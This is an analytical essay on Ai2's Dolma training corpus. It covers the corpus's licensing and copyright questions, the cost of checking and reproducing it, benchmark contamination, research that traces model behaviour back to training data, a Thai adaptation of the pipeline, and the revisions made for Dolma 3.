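On 15 April 2024, Ai2 switched Dolma to ODC-By, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the corpus as long as they credit it. The institute said researchers were using Dolma in ways it hadn't foreseen, such as training multilingual models, and needed more flexibility. People who already had a copy could use it under the new terms.

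The change from the ImpACT licence to ODC-By made research easier but removed a safeguard. The first datasheet listed the licence's limits on use among the measures against harm, and said that Ai2 might email the people who signed it about critical updates. The datasheet in the 2024 paper still describes a licence that prohibits discriminatory uses, but the paper gives the licence as ODC-By, so the passage seems to be left over from ImpACT.

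ODC-By applies only to the collection, and the individual documents' authors keep their copyright. Baack and colleagues noted that many people wrongly believe Dolma is openly licensed. They put it in the middle of three tiers of openness, which is for datasets that anyone can download and reproduce but whose contents are not all under open licences.

### Copyright and the openly licensed alternative

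The team's legal case rested mainly on fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The team cited legal scholars who thought that training a model might qualify, and acknowledged that the question was largely undecided. Many of its sources, such as open-access papers and permissively licensed code, raised fewer problems than the web pages did. The team admitted that these pages might include copyrighted material and that no existing tool could reliably find it in a corpus of this size. It published them partly because all its sources were publicly available and other developers were already training on them.

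Neither fact amounts to permission, though the second supports the aim of studying models as companies build them. An argument that training is fair use may not cover Ai2's decision to also give copies of the text to anyone who wants them.

The main alternative is to use only text whose owners have allowed it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), including Soldaini, gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources for *The Common Pile v0.1*. They cleaned most of the text with the Dolma Toolkit, including its toxicity classifiers.

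Kandpal and colleagues kept a page only if they had good evidence of an open licence, rather than trying to detect copyrighted pages. For web text, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply only to a photograph on the page, so they checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept those where the notice covered all the content. They also rejected whole collections whose licence labels they didn't trust.

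To test whether such text was good enough, they trained two seven-billion-parameter models. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It did well on knowledge and code but worse on everyday reasoning. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2, even though they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

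In a separate comparison of smaller models, FineWeb, a corpus of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most tests. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the project, attributed this in its announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, to FineWeb's larger supply of raw text, which allowed stricter filtering. The Dolma team had faced the same trade-off between the amount of text and the strictness of filtering with its toxicity threshold.

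These results weaken the claim that a capable model needs unlicensed text, at least by the standards of 2023 and 2024. The Dolma team's point about representativeness still applies, because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, which are common on the open web. Dolma is therefore more useful for studying how a commercial model picks up biases or private details from such pages, while the Common Pile is better for releasing a model with less legal risk. Even so, an author who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind.

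As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted work is lawful, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The first appeals court to rule on the question decided against the developer. Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* that the Third Circuit upheld a judgment on 29 September against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material from the legal database Westlaw. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the case involved 2,243 of Westlaw's case summaries and that Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw.

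The ruling's reach is disputed. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect to test the judges' reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that developers of generative models have reason to worry.

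Two lower-court decisions from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, did deal with generative models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both judges limited their rulings to the facts of their cases, and the judge in *Bartz* considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books. All three defendants were companies that had trained their own systems, whereas Ai2 also publishes the training text. The approach in *Bartz* suggests that a court could judge the publication of Dolma separately, even if it found training on Dolma to be fair use.

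## What others could check, repeat and change

Publishing Dolma carried some legal risk, and whether that risk was worth taking depends on what others can do with the release. The team wrote that the toolkit lets others reproduce the corpus. "Reproduce" can mean searching the released text, running the pipeline again on the raw sources, or training models to test whether a filtering decision was good, and these require very different amounts of resources.

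### The cost of checking

Anyone can download Dolma, but searching trillions of tokens quickly requires an index. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, built one for the 7.4 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3, the family of models that Ai2 released in November 2025. Building it took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage. If the machines were busy throughout, that is about a million processor hours, some 40 times the toolkit estimate for filtering all of Dolma's raw text. Other researchers can reuse a public index instead of building their own. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used one that Elazar and colleagues had already made for Dolma 1.7, a later version of the dataset.

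Rerunning the filters is cheaper. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the cost of the first round of filtering for their new corpus, which began with 252.6 billion web pages, at about $11,300 in rented computers. A university department could pay that. Getting the same raw text can be harder. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, and the Olmo 3 team went back as far as 2013, so a researcher can still recover web pages that Dolma's rules deleted. The raw Reddit posts, however, are no longer officially available. Dolma contains the individual posts that passed the filters, but these aren't enough to repeat the Dolma team's comparison of posts with whole threads.

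The cost of retesting a decision follows from a standard estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For one of the Dolma team's ablation runs, that gives:

6 × (1.2 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21

Ettinger and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second on each Nvidia H100 chip, or about 3.2 × 10^14 operations per second by the same formula. At that speed, an ablation run would take one chip about 930 hours and cost $1,900 at their assumed price of $2 an hour. A comparison needs at least two runs. A university group could retest one or two of Dolma's decisions this way, but could hardly retest the whole recipe. Most groups could not train a large model. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million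 at the same price.

Outsiders have run experiments of this size. For *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), researchers trained models of 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters on Dolma 1.7, using between 6 × 10^19 and 3 × 10^21 operations for each. They chose Dolma partly because sections of the Pile had been removed over copyright, so new results on it would no longer be comparable with old ones. They studied how to mix sources and took Dolma's filtering as given, so their work doesn't test it.

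### Looking for test questions

The Dolma team searched its corpus for questions from established benchmarks. It found six benchmarks in full and over 90 percent of HumanEval, a programming test. Anyone with the corpus can repeat the search or extend it to newer tests. One way is to load the test questions into the toolkit's Bloom filter first, so that it flags any matching text in the corpus as a repeat.

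Finding a test in the training data doesn't prove that a model's score is inflated. Ettinger and colleagues checked this on the 100 billion tokens of specialised text that they used late in Olmo 3's training. They trained one model on the original text and another on the text with benchmark questions removed. Without the leaked questions, scores fell substantially on some tests, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. Some of that decline may have come from having fewer practice questions, because the team had also removed over 60,000 of DROP's training examples. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the cleaned text scored higher on it. Marin's developers had seen the same result in their own open model and attributed it to the leaked copies having a different format from the test.

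Some of a Dolma-trained model's HumanEval score may therefore come from memorization, but only an experiment of this kind could measure how much. Searches also miss some benchmark data. The first version of the Olmo 3 team's tool missed one edition of SQuAD because of a preprocessing fault.

### Tracing behaviour to the data

Mozafari and colleagues used their index to study why language models rate some names as more popular than others. They drew people, places, organisations, artworks and products at random from the database Wikidata and counted how often each appeared in Olmo 3's training text. From each group they kept the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent, 2,000 in all. They then repeatedly asked two Olmo models which name in a pair was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking.

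The larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.755 for Wikipedia page views. Mozafari and colleagues concluded that the training text shapes the models' judgements more than outside popularity does.

Their figures don't fully support this. They compare the models and Wikipedia each with the counts, but not with each other. Leaving out the middle of the range also makes the agreement look stronger, because almost any measure can separate very common names from very rare ones. Within each group, the larger model's correlation was still positive but weaker than the headline number, at 0.509 among the common names and 0.308 among the rare ones.

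Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, also tested for cause. They sampled about 5.68 million documents from Olmo 3's training text, estimated how strongly each had influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks, and totalled the estimates for each of 576 categories of topic and format. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, literature, writing about social life and customer-support pages had unusually strong effects on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations. The other three benchmarks, on science and factual knowledge, depended more on technical and explanatory writing.

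The researchers then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literature documents, using further training to weaken what it had learned from them. Its SocialIQA score fell more than it did after unlearning random literature documents. The result held for models trained on two other open corpora, although the influential categories differed. Matlin and colleagues call this partial validation, which is fair, since unlearning a text only approximates never having trained on it. Both studies depend on knowing what the model was trained on, so they are good evidence for the Dolma team's claim that some research needs the data itself.

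### A Thai corpus built with Dolma's tools

In *Mangosteen*, Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) adapted Dolma's pipeline to build a Thai corpus of 47 billion tokens. Wannaphong Phatthiyaphaibun explained why in Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models*: "We do not have enough developers to build a data-curation pipeline from scratch."

Thai writers don't put spaces between words or normally end sentences with a full stop, and several of Dolma's steps assume both. Paragraph deduplication worked worst. According to Ai2, deduplicating sentences and paragraphs removed almost all the data of the team adapting Dolma to Thai. In the paper, the team says only that the paragraph step was ineffective, because a line break in Thai web text doesn't reliably mark the end of a paragraph. They dropped the step and kept Dolma's Bloom filter for repeated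 web addresses and whole documents.

The Thai team dropped the C4 rule about end punctuation, the only C4 rule the Dolma team had kept, and used the others. It also raised Gopher's minimum length from 50 words to 200, because most shorter pages were of low quality or came from pornographic and gambling sites. It added a rule to remove pages that broke off with a phrase like "read more".

FastText identified too many pages as Thai. In a sample of 200,000 pages, it gave 8,008 a score above 0.5 even though at most 40 percent of their characters were Thai. The team instead required at least half of a page's characters to be Thai. This test wouldn't work for English, because many other languages use the same alphabet. The team also trained new filters for adult and gambling content and adjusted the phone-number pattern.

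To test these steps, the team trained GPT-2, a small older model with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens from each cleaning stage. By the formula above, each run used about 1/145 as much compute as a Dolma ablation. Each score below is the average of two parts of SEA-HELM, a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages.

| Data after each step | Documents (millions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Thai Common Crawl | 202 | 7.04 |
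| Language filter | 175 | 9.21 |
| Quality rules | 35.6 | 17.64 |
| Deduplication | 26.0 | 12.29 |
| Content filters | 25.1 | 17.80 |

The quality rules brought most of the gain. Deduplication appears to hurt performance, and the content filters appear to reverse the loss by removing fewer than a million more documents. Such a small change in the data is unlikely to account for a gain of more than five points, so much of the change across the last three rows is probably noise. The experiment is stronger evidence for the pipeline as a whole than for each step.

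The team also ran its pipeline on the Thai part of FineWeb2, a corpus that other researchers had already cleaned. This removed about half of the documents and raised the SEA-HELM score from 11.34 to 15.68, though the score on a second benchmark fell from 2.55 to 2.49. Finally, the team continued training SEA-LION, an existing eight-billion-parameter model, on the full Thai corpus. The resulting model averaged 43.4 on SEA-HELM, compared with 39.3 for SEA-LION, but scored lower on safety, at 6.6 compared with 17.2.

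The project is good evidence that open tools help, because a team without the staff to write its own pipeline got a working one and could replace the parts that failed. It also shows that Dolma's recipe doesn't transfer unchanged, since following it exactly would have destroyed the Thai corpus. The reasons for the settings were as useful here as the settings themselves, because a reader who knows that the paragraph step relies on line breaks can guess that it may fail in Thai, which they couldn't tell from a list of thresholds.

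### What Ai2 changed

Ai2 has revised the recipe too. Dolma 1.7 consisted of 15 corpora, and KenLM, the software behind CCNet's Wikipedia-likeness score, divided two of them into groups. Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, changed much more. The table compares it with the version described in the Dolma paper.

| Step | Dolma 1.6 | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Web snapshots | 25, from 2020 to 2023 | 104, from 2013 to 2024 |
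| Language | English score of 0.5 or more, early in the process | 0.65 or more, after most of the fixed rules |
| Fixed rules | Gopher's, plus one from C4 | Mostly those of DCLM, another open corpus |
| Quality classifier | None | Lowest 40% of each topic dropped, best text repeated |
| Exact copies | Same address, then same text | Same text (67% of documents) |
| Near-duplicates | No separate step | MinHash (23% of remaining documents) |
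| Repeated passages | Identical paragraphs | Repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more (14% of text) |
| Reddit posts | 89 billion tokens | None in the main pretraining mix |

Ai2 adopted both methods that the original recipe lacked. MinHash catches near-copies that exact matching misses. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five tokens and computes short signatures from them, so pages that share most of their runs are likely to match. The software then compares the suspected copies directly and keeps the most recently crawled one.

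Ettinger and colleagues relied on the known benefits of deduplication and on earlier findings that repeating a document stops helping soon after the first few repeats. They removed as many copies as they could, then repeated the best pages.

They trained a FastText classifier to choose those pages, using mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions as examples of good text, and ordinary web pages as examples of poor text. They then compared ways of using its scores by training models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Models trained on only the top 5, 10, 30 or 50 percent of pages did worse on questions, maths and code than models trained on a mix that repeated the best pages up to seven times and included fewer copies of the middling ones.

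Every option in that test used the classifier, so the result shows how to use the scores but not whether a classifier beats fixed rules. The team followed DCLM for the classifier. Ai2 was therefore revising its recipe partly based on other people's published work, which is how research should progress according to the argument for openness.

The objection that such filters mistake resemblance for quality still applies, since they now favor text that resembles a helpful answer. Ettinger and colleagues kept the classifier from discarding whole subjects by scoring pages only against others on the same topic. But they chose the balance between topics based on small models' benchmark results, which greatly increased the share of science and software.

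They also improved the treatment of personal information, at least in the academic PDFs they added. One language model flagged sensitive details and a second identified the type of document, so the team could keep a conference paper that listed its authors' employers but remove a bank statement. Dolma's search patterns couldn't make such distinctions. This step removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs remaining at that stage.

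*Olmo 3* states in its main text that the software keeps at least one copy of each repeated passage, but states in its appendix that all copies are removed. As with Dolma, anyone rebuilding the corpus would still have to consult the code.

### Limits of the argument for publication

Few outsiders can afford full training runs on what Ai2 publishes, however well it is documented, so they can check individual claims but can't audit a whole recipe. Many useful checks need much less computing power. A public index saves others from building their own, and the Thai team learned something from very small models. Ai2 also released a 150-billion-token sample of Dolma 3 for people with less computing power. Still, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues had only 2,000 H100 hours for their project, enough for about two of the Dolma team's ablation runs, and described this as effectively one full trial.

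A second doubt is whether a filter that helps a small model in an ablation will also help a large one. Small models often score no better than chance on maths, code and multiple-choice questions, so Ettinger and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the correct answer, which improves before they start choosing it. The team also compared 25 models of different sizes to see which tests gave a usable signal at small scale, and removed some tests that were too noisy.

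These steps make small experiments more informative, but they don't show that any particular filter helps at 32 billion parameters. The team developed its recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the large one. Olmo 3's good results support the recipe as a whole but don't show which choices produced them. It therefore remains uncertain whether most of Dolma's individual decisions help large models, though their publication lets someone with a larger budget test them.

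The third doubt is about money and people. Soldaini, Lo and Groeneveld, who were also core contributors to Olmo 3, have left for Microsoft. Even with them, the project relied on outside help, including a US government laboratory's computers and support from Microsoft's cloud service.

People can keep using Dolma under its licence whatever Ai2 does next, and the written record matters more once the people who remember the decisions have left. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss project Apertus also publish their training data. But the data becomes dated. Dolma 3's web pages stop at the end of 2024, and its Wikipedia text, carried over from the original Dolma, dates from March 2023. Keeping existing copies costs little, but someone has to pay for the next version.
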